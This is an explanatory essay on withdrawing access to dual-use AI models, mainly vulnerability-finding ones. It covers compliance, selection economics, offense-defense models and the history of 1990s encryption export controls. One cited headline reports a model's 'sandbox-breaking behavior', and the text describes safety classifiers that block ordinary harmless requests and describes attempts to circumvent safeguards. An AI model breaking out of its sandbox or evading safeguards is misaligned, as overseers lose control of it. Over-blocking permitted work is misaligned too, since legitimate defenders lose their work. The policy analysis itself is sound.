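# Who complies when access to dual-use AI is withdrawn

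## What withdrawing access means and whom it reaches

A technology is dual-use when it can protect or harm, often through the same action. Some AI models are now dual-use, most plainly in computer security, where a model that finds weaknesses in a program can help its owner repair them or help an intruder get in. Developers and governments have responded by limiting who may use such models and for what purposes. Access withdrawal means any such limit that takes a capability away from people who had it or would have had it, from a ban on one account to the removal of a model for everyone. The most prominent case came in June 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline for all customers to comply with a US export-control order. The trade publication SC Media reported that more than 100 security leaders and experts signed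 an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

### The claim and its rival

The critics claim that restrictions affect law-abiding users first. A hospital's security team stops using a model the day a rule forbids it, while a ransomware gang, which already breaks more serious laws, looks for a way around it. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that attackers will continue whether or not the United States slows public access to the best models, and that banks, hospitals and utilities will remain exposed while they wait for access.

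People hold stronger and weaker versions of this view. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in the handling of software flaws, argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that such controls hurt defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers". Brian Williamson, a policy consultant writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, allowed that restrictions might delay determined hackers, and thought that at worst they put defenders at a disadvantage. Jaya Baloo, security chief of the company Aisle, said in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that access policies hurt security teams a lot more than they hinder attackers. Proof that a ban had slowed attackers by six months would refute Moussouris's claim but not Williamson's. Whether Baloo's claim held would depend on how much defenders lost in the same six months.

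Baloo also gave the best statement of the rival view, before arguing against it. On this view, a capable model lets novices use years of expert knowledge, so the danger comes less from elite state hackers, who already have the skill, than from growth in the number of people who can mount a sophisticated attack. Access controls are therefore worth having even if they don't stop the elite, because they slow attackers down, raise their costs and reduce the number of people who can quickly weaponize a newly discovered technique. She likened them to export controls on advanced hardware, which are imperfect but may still gain time.

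A rule that withdraws access can take the tool from law-abiding users on the first day and still leave fewer attackers at the end of the year. The two sides disagree about the balance between these effects, in large part because they have different attackers in mind.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner never intended, such as hand over private data. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Security teams also write a milder kind of exploit, called a proof of concept, to show that a flaw is real and worth fixing.

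A user who asks a model to check code for flaws may want to repair them responsibly or to break in, and the request reads the same either way. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses almost this example. The same problem arises when a defender has patched a flaw and wants to test the patch, because the test has to attempt the attack that the patch should prevent. Moussouris argued for this reason that nobody can remove the ability to write such tests without making a model worse at fixing bugs. People who spoke to Axios for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) said the concern behind the June 2026 order centred on a way to get proofs of concept out of Fable 5.

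Defenders and attackers take the same early steps, but later a defender reports or repairs the flaw, while an attacker goes on to steal passwords, hide, and run malicious software on other people's machines. OpenAI draws its line near that point. Under the policy described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it refuses less when approved defenders analyse malware or validate patches, but still blocks credential theft, stealth and attacks on third parties. Refusing to help with the later steps hinders defence relatively little, apart from the professional testers whom companies hire to attack them, whereas refusing to help with the early steps hinders both attackers and defenders.

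Whether a provider can withdraw access also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can watch how people use it and cut them off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, and its maker cannot take back those copies. Asked whether such models are insurance for defenders or a gift to attackers, Baloo said they are "unquestionably both".

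### Forms of withdrawal, and who has to obey

Five forms of withdrawal are in use for hosted models. They differ in who must act and in what restrains a user who does not want to comply.

| Form | Who has to act | What holds back an unwilling user |
|---|---|---|
| Model pulled for everyone | The provider, and firms whose products rely on the model | The model answers nobody |
| Bar by nationality or region | The provider, resellers, and employers of barred people | Checks on identity, location or ownership |
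| Account ban | The provider | Checks that stop the same person from returning |
| Filter on one kind of request | The provider | The accuracy of the filter |
| Release to vetted users only | The provider and the applicant | The vetting, and the security of approved accounts |

Compliance means giving up access because a rule requires it, which is different from being technically shut out. A restriction that relies on honest declarations removes people who tell the truth, while people who lie can keep their access. Withdrawing a model from everyone avoids that problem because attackers and defenders lose the same access at the same time. Any difference between them then depends on what they use instead.

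A ban based on nationality is hard to apply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the June order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and so suspended everyone. This is over-compliance, which means giving up more than a rule requires because a narrower response is impractical. The duty to comply also extends well beyond the provider, to companies with their own lawyers and their own reasons for caution. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that a company might have to find and block every internal tool that passes requests to a controlled model, and that letting a foreign employee use such a model inside the United States could count as an export.

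Some companies have got around regional bans, which fits the critics' claim. Anthropic already prohibited use of its services in certain regions, including China, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that companies from those regions kept getting access, for instance through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic responded by extending the ban to any organisation more than 50 per cent owned by companies based in an unsupported region. The announcement gave no figures, so it doesn't show how many companies the original ban had kept out.

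Unlike other ways of withdrawing access, an account ban is based on something the user did. In principle, it therefore affects wrongdoers, and law-abiding users only when the provider misjudges them.

A filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says its filter blocks plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. As a "safety margin", it also blocks some requests that the company believes are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip past. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and after the June dispute it added a classifier that flags still more harmless requests during routine coding. The withdrawal is partial because a weaker model answers the requests that the filter blocks.

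How much defenders lose to filtering can change. By November, the successor Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic called as strong as before, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If that holds in ordinary use, the earlier filter blocked some of defenders' work without adding protection.

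Release to vetted users reverses the default, so nobody has access until they are approved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms, Fable with strong safeguards for all users and Mythos for organisations that apply and pass a check. Governments can also do the approving. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had cleared, and that the company said this should not become the long-term default.

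### Four groups

Whom a restriction reaches depends on what people can do about it, and for that purpose "defenders" and "attackers" are each too broad.

Vetted defenders are those a provider or government has checked, such as large software makers, security companies and infrastructure operators. Ordinary defenders are everyone else who protects systems, such as the two-person IT office of a town council, the volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software, or the graduate student who studies bugs. A low-resource attacker has little skill, money or patience and depends on tools that are easy to get. A well-resourced attacker, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can pay for tools, wait for them or build its own.

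*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how developers might favour defenders when granting access, lists in general terms how strong adversaries could still get capable models. They could use open models just behind the best ones, steal models, or develop their own. The paper also accepts that a managed release of a risky model would leave out small businesses and the general public, because they are less able to use it securely and fewer people depend on them. But, as Baloo pointed out, large organisations can use staff and money to make up for not having a tool, while small ones may have no other way to make up for a shortage of staff. Small teams also maintain much of the software that everyone else runs.

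An ordinary defender and a low-resource attacker can look much alike to a provider. Both may have a cheap account, no institution behind them and no record to check, and both ask about flaws in code, so a measure that shuts out one tends to shut out the other. Critics count the ordinary defenders kept out and those who hold the rival view count the low-resource attackers kept out, but both may be counting the effects of the same rule.

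### Deterring, denying, delaying and detecting

Arguments about whether a restriction "works" often confuse four effects. A restriction deters when an attacker doesn't try because the effort or the risk of getting caught is too great. It denies when an attacker tries but cannot get the capability by any route. It delays when the attacker gets the capability later than they otherwise would have. It detects when the attempt exposes the attacker. If a banned group resumed work with another model after a month, the restriction would have delayed the group but not denied it the capability.

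Delaying access to a capability helps only if defenders use the time. The period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is an adaptation buffer. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) defends Anthropic's limited release of an earlier Mythos model as providing "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models spread. Vetted release and full withdrawal may delay attackers equally, but only vetted release lets some defenders use the tool in the meantime.

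Withdrawing access can make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a plan that assumed some people would get past the model's safeguards. The company aimed to make each success narrow or very expensive, and to keep customer data for 30 days so that it could spot misuse and shut it down. This works only if the attacker is using a model on the provider's computers. If a ban pushes someone to an open-weight model, no provider is monitoring what they do with it. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that with an outright ban "you effectively do lose control of it" because people find other ways.

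### What evidence would decide the question

Anyone judging a withdrawal would want to know who lost access, what they used instead, and what then happened to attacks and repairs. A count of closed accounts doesn't show any of this unless it separates the four groups.

The critics' case needs the most care on substitution, meaning a move to another tool that does the same job fully or in part. Critics often argue that a ban is pointless because other models can do the same work. Anthropic, an interested party, tested this after the June order and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws that had worried the government. But if an equal substitute is available, defenders can use it too, and the ban does them little harm. The critics' case therefore holds only if attackers can switch more easily than defenders. There is reason to expect this. Greenberg Traurig advised companies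 to review internal policies, customer commitments and validation procedures before moving work to a different model, and criminal groups don't have to complete such a review. The size of the difference is still an empirical question.

Outcomes are even harder to interpret. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe, a security practitioner who favours openness, argued that if attackers had been short of new flaws to exploit, AI would by now have caused a visible surge in breaches, which had not happened. He granted that many intrusions go unobserved and said he would support locking down a model if the evidence changed. His observation is useful, but it concerns the arrival of AI tools rather than their withdrawal, and a supporter of restrictions could cite the absence of a surge as a sign that safeguards were working.

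No single body of evidence covers all of this. Eight kinds bear on it, each with a main weakness:

- Economic theory predicts whom a restriction removes, but its answers follow from assumptions about costs and substitutes that nobody has measured well.
- The export controls on encryption in the 1990s left a long record, though encryption mainly shields its user, whereas a model that finds flaws can also serve an attack directly.
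- Controls on hacking tools come closer to the AI case, but negotiators softened the broadest rule after protests, so part of the record concerns harm that people feared.
- Before-and-after studies of limits on pathogen research can count papers, and cannot count accidents or attacks that never happened.
- Natural experiments, in which a government or company cut off an AI service, show real switching, mostly by ordinary users over short periods.
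- Observations of attackers come largely from the companies that caught them and miss whoever escaped notice.
- Capability tests show how soon another model matches a restricted one on a set task, which is some way from an attacker using it in the field.
- Defenders' reports describe losses at first hand, from people with an interest in keeping the tool.

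## What theory says about whom a restriction removes

### The selection argument

In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria objected that laws against carrying weapons disarm "those only who are not disposed to commit the crime". He reasoned that a person willing to break the gravest laws will hardly respect a minor one, and concluded that such laws leave victims worse off and attackers better off.

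Economists have since generalised the idea. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice, in which people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Applied to a ban on a tool, the reasoning has four steps.

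1. Breaking the ban brings a gain, b, which is how much more useful the tool is than the best permitted alternative.
2. It also brings an expected penalty, the chance of getting caught, p, multiplied by what getting caught would cost, F. That cost includes lost contracts, licences and reputation as well as fines.
3. People differ in all three. A hospital has auditors, lawyers and a licence to lose, while a ransomware gang has little more to lose.
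4. Anyone for whom pF is greater than b gives up the tool, so the ban first removes those with the most to lose from breaking it.

Each step is sound, but the list leaves out the effort of evasion. Beccaria's conclusion depends on the arms laws being rules "the violation of which is so easy", since anyone could hide a knife. Reaching a hosted model after a ban, however, takes money, time or skill. If e stands for that burden, a person keeps using the tool only when b is greater than pF + e.

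The extra term, e, changes who leaves. A low-resource attacker who fears no penalty may still give up because e exceeds anything they hoped to gain. Where a ban relies on honest declarations, e is close to zero, so the hospital gives up access while the attackers keep it. As the barrier gets harder to pass, low-resource attackers also start to drop out, until mainly well-resourced ones remain. The selection argument is therefore strongest against weakly enforced bans.

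Raising the penalty is a poor substitute for a better barrier. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of getting caught, and found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best. *Deterrence and avoidance*, another theoretical paper, finds that when offenders can invest in avoidance, heavier punishment or enforcement may fail to deter and may even increase crime. For example, an offender who has paid for good concealment could then offend repeatedly at little extra risk. With AI, a larger penalty would most affect companies that were going to comply anyway, while a state agency could respond by hiding better.

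### A test from outside AI

Controls on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs offer a partial test of Beccaria's argument, since most buyers have lawful uses for these chemicals. If the argument always held, such controls would never affect the drug trade.

In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies covering 37 controls and enforcement actions, most of them in the United States and most aimed at methamphetamine. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The effects of those 14 lasted from months to seven years. After a 1989 US law made wholesalers keep records of sales of listed chemicals, the price of heroin rose by 93 per cent, its purity fell by 40 per cent, and supply stayed lower for two to five years.

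The failures had three causes. Some controls covered chemicals that drug makers weren't using, some affected only small-scale producers, and some failed because suppliers found new sources or routes. Cocaine production is an example of the last. Regulators had controlled potassium permanganate since 1989. In the early 2000s, US production and exports of a direct substitute, sodium permanganate, surged shortly before regulators controlled it too.

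The effect of a control also seems to have depended on where it applied. Five of the ten wholesale controls worked, compared with seven of the 25 aimed at shops. Both closures of companies that were diverting chemicals also had an effect. These numbers are small, and seven of the studies had a high risk that other events had influenced the results. Still, the results are evidence against the strong claim that restrictions never impede offenders.

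The review doesn't show that the controls were worthwhile, because it covered drug supply, use and harm but not the burden on people who wanted the chemicals for lawful purposes. The comparison with AI is also loose, because a drug maker needs new chemicals for every batch, while someone with a copy of an open-weight model can use it indefinitely.

### A simple model

A ban can remove some attackers and still do more harm than good. In *Regulating harmless activity to fight crime*, Baumann and Friehe (2014) argue that restricting a harmless activity connected to a harmful one can be worthwhile when the benefit from changing offenders' choices outweighs the effect on law-abiding people, whose choices are also distorted.

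The illustrative model below applies this kind of condition to access withdrawal. It does not come from any published study, and all its numbers are invented.

Net security gain = sum over attackers of L(1 − s)V − sum over defenders of L(1 − s)V

Here L is the share of a group that loses access, weighted by how much its members used the tool. The quality of the best substitute is s, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the tool). V is the security value at stake, meaning the harm that defenders would prevent with the tool or that attackers would cause with it. Suppose a ban forbids everyone to use a hosted model, but the model still runs somewhere, so some people can get around the ban.

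| Group | L | s | V | L(1 − s)V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.95 | 0.8 | 100 | 19.0 |
| Low-resource attackers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 30 | 9.6 |
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 60 | 1.2 |

Attackers lose 10.8 in total and defenders lose 19.0, so the ban worsens security by a net 8.2, even though it shuts out four fifths of the low-resource attackers.

Now suppose that vetted access lets most defenders back in, which cuts their L from 0.95 to 0.35. Their loss falls from 19.0 to 7.0, and the net becomes +3.8. The gain would disappear if attackers used leaked approved accounts to recover more than about a third of what they had lost.

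The blanket ban could also do more good than harm if attackers were more dangerous than assumed in the table. Its benefits would equal its harms if V were about 1.76 times higher for both groups of attackers (19.0 divided by 10.8). The same would be true if defenders had a better substitute, with an s of about 0.89 instead of 0.8, because their loss would then fall to match the attackers'.

Setting L to 1 for every group, as if the provider had switched the model off completely, removes the effect of selection. Defenders would then lose 20.0 and attackers 18.0, for a net of −2.0. On these numbers, roughly three quarters of the harm done by the evadable ban comes from attackers' greater success in evading it, and the rest from differences in substitutes and in what is at stake.

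If s is the same for every group, changing it affects the size of the net effect but not whether it is a gain or a loss.

Nobody has measured all of these inputs for any real withdrawal. The input s comes closest, because testers can compare two AI models on the same task, although a test score leaves out the time and trouble of switching. A provider can estimate L fairly well for defenders by counting the customers it cuts off. It can count only the attackers it recognised, so L for attackers is largely a guess. V is a guess for every group, though only the ratios between the groups' values affect the sign of the result. The model also ignores time, including any adaptation buffer that a ban creates before a good substitute appears.

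### Those in the middle lose most

The low value of s for low-resource attackers has some theoretical support. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. They argued that publication matters to a would-be attacker only if the attacker can apply the knowledge and could not have got it otherwise. Those who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, skilled enough to use the research but not to discover it themselves.

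Who benefits from a publication depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps highly capable groups that had just missed it, while finished code helps less capable groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Ready-made exploit code also helps people with very little expertise. A model that anyone can instruct in plain language is closer to finished code than to a paper, so withdrawing it should hinder the least skilled attackers most.

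The same reasoning applies to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that large technology companies often have the expertise to work out a defence on their own. A town council's IT office lacks that expertise. It can use a bug-finding model but not build one, so it is also in the middle of the zone. The table doesn't show this difference because it has a single row for defenders, but the difference matters if a vetting scheme readmits only large companies.

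Shevlane and Dafoe also answered two arguments against restriction. The first is that states can do the research anyway. They replied that one should consider all wrongdoers together, not just the most capable. The second is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. For withdrawals, that means imagining that every provider withdraws access at once.

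This advice is sensible, but acting together doesn't guarantee a better result. If every substitute disappeared, s would be zero throughout the table. Attackers would lose 36 and defenders 95, for a net of −59. Coordination increases the losses on both sides, and it helps only if the balance was already favourable or the lost substitutes had mattered mostly to attackers.

They tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. When criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, they exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software patch can fix. By contrast, programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it with little effort. The case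 for restriction is therefore weaker for a model that finds software flaws than for one that clones voices.

However, that contrast comes from the disclosure of single flaws. A model that finds thousands at once could overwhelm the people who write and install patches, and Shevlane and Dafoe themselves listed the number of people working on solutions among the factors that affect whether disclosure helps defence.

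### When both sides lose the same tool

Even a withdrawal that affects attackers and defenders equally can shift the balance between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. One of their cases was the search for zero days, flaws that a program's makers and users don't yet know about.

Suppose that a system contains N flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D. The attacker gets a usable zero day only by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number is

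E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender missed any given one. With ten flaws in the system, the formula gives these results:

| Attacker's effort (A) | Defender's effort (D) | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.0 |

When attacker and defender both put little effort into finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each can find more than half of the flaws, further effort by both leaves the attacker fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can eventually cover the whole front.

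A withdrawal reverses the process. If it reduces both sides from 5 to 2, the attacker ends up with fewer zero days. If it reduces both from 8 to 5, the attacker ends up with more, although each side has lost the same amount. The worst outcome in the table, 4.0, occurs when only the defender loses capability, which is what critics of restriction fear.

Nobody knows which part of the curve describes real software, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected better automated tools to have an ambiguous effect in the short run. In the long run, they expected defence to win if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. When they wrote, people could still find flaws by hand that automated tools missed. AI models have since increased both sides' effort, but the number of remaining flaws is still unknown.

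Two of the model's assumptions affect what it implies about bans, in opposite directions. First, it treats attackers' and defenders' discoveries as unrelated, but people using the same AI model may well find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that more overlap favours the defender. A ban that drives the two sides to different tools could reduce the overlap and so help attackers. Second, the model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If patches take months, defenders gain less from a powerful search tool than the formula implies, and lose less when a ban removes it.

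### Driving misuse out of sight

A restriction can affect monitoring as well as how much capability each side keeps. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative moves demand to informal channels and to providers beyond the reach of Western regulation. The total risk may then fall only slightly, while the authorities see less of it.

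Some of the evidence is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This proves that evasion happens, but measuring how much the controls prevented would require knowing how many chips the buyers would have bought without them. Gomes also points to the more than two million public models on the sharing site Hugging Face, but that count doesn't show how many could replace a withdrawn model.

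In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This supports Gomes on displacement and weakens the selection argument, which depends on law-abiding people obeying. If staff ignore bans, defenders' L may be lower than 0.95. But the survey can't be used to estimate L, because an organisation counts towards the 69 per cent even if only a few people broke the rule.

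A small extension of the model shows when displacement would matter. Suppose the provider of a monitored model would detect and stop a fraction q of an attacker's misuse. The attacker can then do harm of (1 − q)V with that model and sV with an unmonitored substitute, so withdrawing access reduces harm only if q is less than 1 − s. For the low-resource attackers in the table, this threshold is 0.4. If monitoring would stop more than 40 per cent of their misuse, letting them keep monitored access leads to less harm than removing them. For well-resourced attackers the threshold is only 0.1, though they are also the hardest to detect. Values of q for real providers are unknown.

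Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but says that the benefit depends on what else is available. For example, subsidised access to monitored cloud services could keep more users where someone can audit them. His preferred solution is to build checks into AI chips, because hardware is easier to trace than files. He concedes that existing chips would remain in use for years with few or no such checks.

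### Teaching defenders' AI to attack

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the economics of attack to argue against relying on restriction. For years, they say, a shortage of skilled people protected most organisations. Writing a sophisticated exploit took so much expert labour that attackers saved it for valuable targets. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it cheap to try tailored attacks on thousands of targets, so an attacker can profit even if nearly all the attacks fail.

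They then argue that each of the usual protections, from filtering training data to controlling access, fails against someone who runs an open-weight model or builds their own. They consider attacks by AI agents inevitable and conclude that defenders need agents that can attack, to find out what attackers will do before it happens.

Zhuo and colleagues' reasoning is persuasive about the attacker they describe, who is technically sophisticated and mainly short of labour. It doesn't show that safeguards fail against people who can't run or modify a model themselves, and they grant that safeguards might slow harmful use for a time. Their economic argument also gives some support to restriction. If attackers profit from many cheap attempts, a substitute that succeeds less often or costs more per attempt makes the least rewarding targets unprofitable again. Those targets tend to be small organisations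 with weak defences. How many would become safer depends on how thin attackers' margins are, which the paper doesn't estimate.

One objection they consider is that criminals may avoid AI agents because the agents are unreliable. They reply that early phishing kits, ready-made packages for stealing passwords through fake messages and websites, were also unreliable but still made money at scale. They add that automating even part of an attack could change its economics.

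Despite their paper's title, Zhuo and colleagues propose a form of restricted access. They would grade attack-capable agents by measured ability and release them in stages. The agents would work only inside isolated, closely logged copies of real systems. Developers would use the results to train separate agents that find, explain and repair flaws, and would release those agents widely. This proposal is in some tension with their warning that gated models can leak or be copied, though even a leaky restriction could leave time to adapt.

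In the model, the repair agents would give defenders a better substitute. If the agents raised defenders' s from 0.8 to 0.9 and did nothing for attackers, defenders would lose 9.5 under the blanket ban and the net would change from −8.2 to +1.3. But fully testing a patch means attempting the attack it should stop. If the repair agents can do this, attackers can try to use them to carry out the attack, and if they can't, defenders will have to trust patches they haven't fully tested.

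## The record of encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s the United States tried to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption, and enough time has passed to see who went without it. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who once advised the Clinton administration, told Scientific American that he saw a parallel between the dispute over those controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

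### From munition to retail product

US law classed encryption as a munition, whatever its purpose. Exporters needed a separate State Department licence for each product and customer, and the department decided largely on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Getting a licence could take months, and companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer would be.

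*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) is the fullest short history. Diffie and Landau both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in freer exports. They point out that for ordinary dual-use goods, which the Commerce Department handled, officials had to consider whether a buyer could get the same thing from another country. The law on munitions had no such test, so officials could refuse an export even when the refusal would achieve nothing.

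The NSA first tried to restrain research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records that an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The university took legal advice and the talk went ahead. After failing to restrain research, the government concentrated on controlling products.

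Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. This never worked well, because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. Under a 1992 deal, the government quickly approved products with keys no longer than 40 bits.

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try them one by one, and each added bit doubles the work. The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56 bits, so a search took 2^16 = 65,536 times as long. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. At the same speed, finding a 56-bit key would have taken roughly 5,500 years.

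People were already getting around these limits. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote an email program called Pretty Good Privacy with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, and the case ended without explanation. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read, and the government didn't challenge it. In 1993 the government proposed a stronger standard, Clipper, with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but hardly anyone adopted it.

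In 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, along with the staff who had handled them. For the next two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop systems for recovering encryption keys. The government relaxed the 56-bit rules further in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

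On 14 January 2000, new rules made key length largely irrelevant and let companies sell retail products abroad after a single review. The government kept the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

Diffie and Landau attribute the change partly to internet commerce and open-source software. They add that the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial products, which would not be secure enough for them if export rules discouraged companies from building in good security. The controls had therefore harmed the government's own defenses.

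### One weak version for everybody

The controls did not limit what Americans could use at home, but many Americans got weak encryption anyway. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Developing a second, stronger version for the home market added expense, and the two versions had to work together. Foreign customers could also see that they were getting the weaker one. Companies would have accepted these drawbacks if American buyers had insisted on security, but few did.

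This was over-compliance, like Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to suspend everyone. It was common but not universal, since some companies, notably the browser makers Netscape and Microsoft, made two versions.

Diffie and Landau go further and argue that officials came to value the controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad. The domestic effect is easier to establish than the motive. Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council panel that wrote the 1996 National Academies report had security clearances. The panel found that export policy was hampering the use of strong encryption inside the United States, and recommended making products with DES easy to export. Even the Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged in a joint study that year that the controls may have discouraged US companies from improving the security of general-purpose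 software.

### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls wanted to show that foreigners could already buy what Americans were forbidden to sell them. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, listed 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. They began with a survey that had run from 1993 to 1997, then appealed for additions on cryptographers' mailing lists and searched the web and the trade press. Some of the researchers had bought or downloaded foreign products over the years and judged them about as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

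At least 167 of the 805 foreign products used algorithms that allowed keys longer than 56 bits. These 167 matter more than the total because US companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely by 1999, so only the stronger foreign products offered encryption that US export rules still restricted.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier repeated the exercise during a later dispute over whether governments should require "backdoors", hidden means of reading encrypted data. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) lists 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter supplied most of the first 600, and the team found the rest in app stores, code-sharing sites and published lists. Forty-four per cent of the foreign products were free. The team saw no difference in quality between foreign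 and American products, but it relied on marketing material, which is weaker evidence than a test.

Both surveys probably missed many products, so foreign supply was at least as large as they reported. But they counted products, not users, so a program with a dozen users added as much to the total as one with millions. Schneier and colleagues noted that the most widely used products were American. They also wrote that the 1999 survey had shown that controls did nothing to reduce availability, but the survey could not have shown this, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without controls.

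Encryption was used much less than the product counts might suggest. In 2000, a year after Hoffman's team found its 805 products, Diffie and Landau still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as "minuscule". The Commerce Department and NSA study had found that US software dominated world markets and customers couldn't tell how strong a product's encryption was. Buyers who wanted strong encryption had to know that the usual product was weak, find another, and persuade the people they communicated with to use it too.

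The clearest case of substitution in the 1999 survey involves Brokat, a German company founded in 1994 that offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Its customers were defenders who switched successfully. The survey has no comparable evidence about criminals or hostile states.

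Schneier and colleagues nevertheless concluded that switching would be easy for anyone with a reason to evade surveillance. They expected a backdoor law to catch only criminals who were too ignorant or too lazy to switch, and thought the police would catch most of those anyway through other mistakes. This is a larger concession than it seems, because such criminals are low-resource attackers, the group that a restriction should affect most. The survey also has no data on how many of them the police would have caught without the law.

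### Weak encryption after the rules had gone

The protocol that protects web traffic, now called TLS, dates from the years of the controls, and its early versions included "export-grade" options with 512-bit public keys. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an insecure connection, needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers for the same strength, so 512 bits is weak. After 2000 nobody had to support these options, but many servers still accepted them.

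In 2015 researchers announced two flaws, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, that made this old code dangerous to people with modern browsers. An attacker able to intercept a connection could make the browser and server use an export-grade key, even though the browser had not requested one. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic. FREAK relied on programming mistakes in browsers and other software, while Logjam relied on a flaw in the protocol itself.

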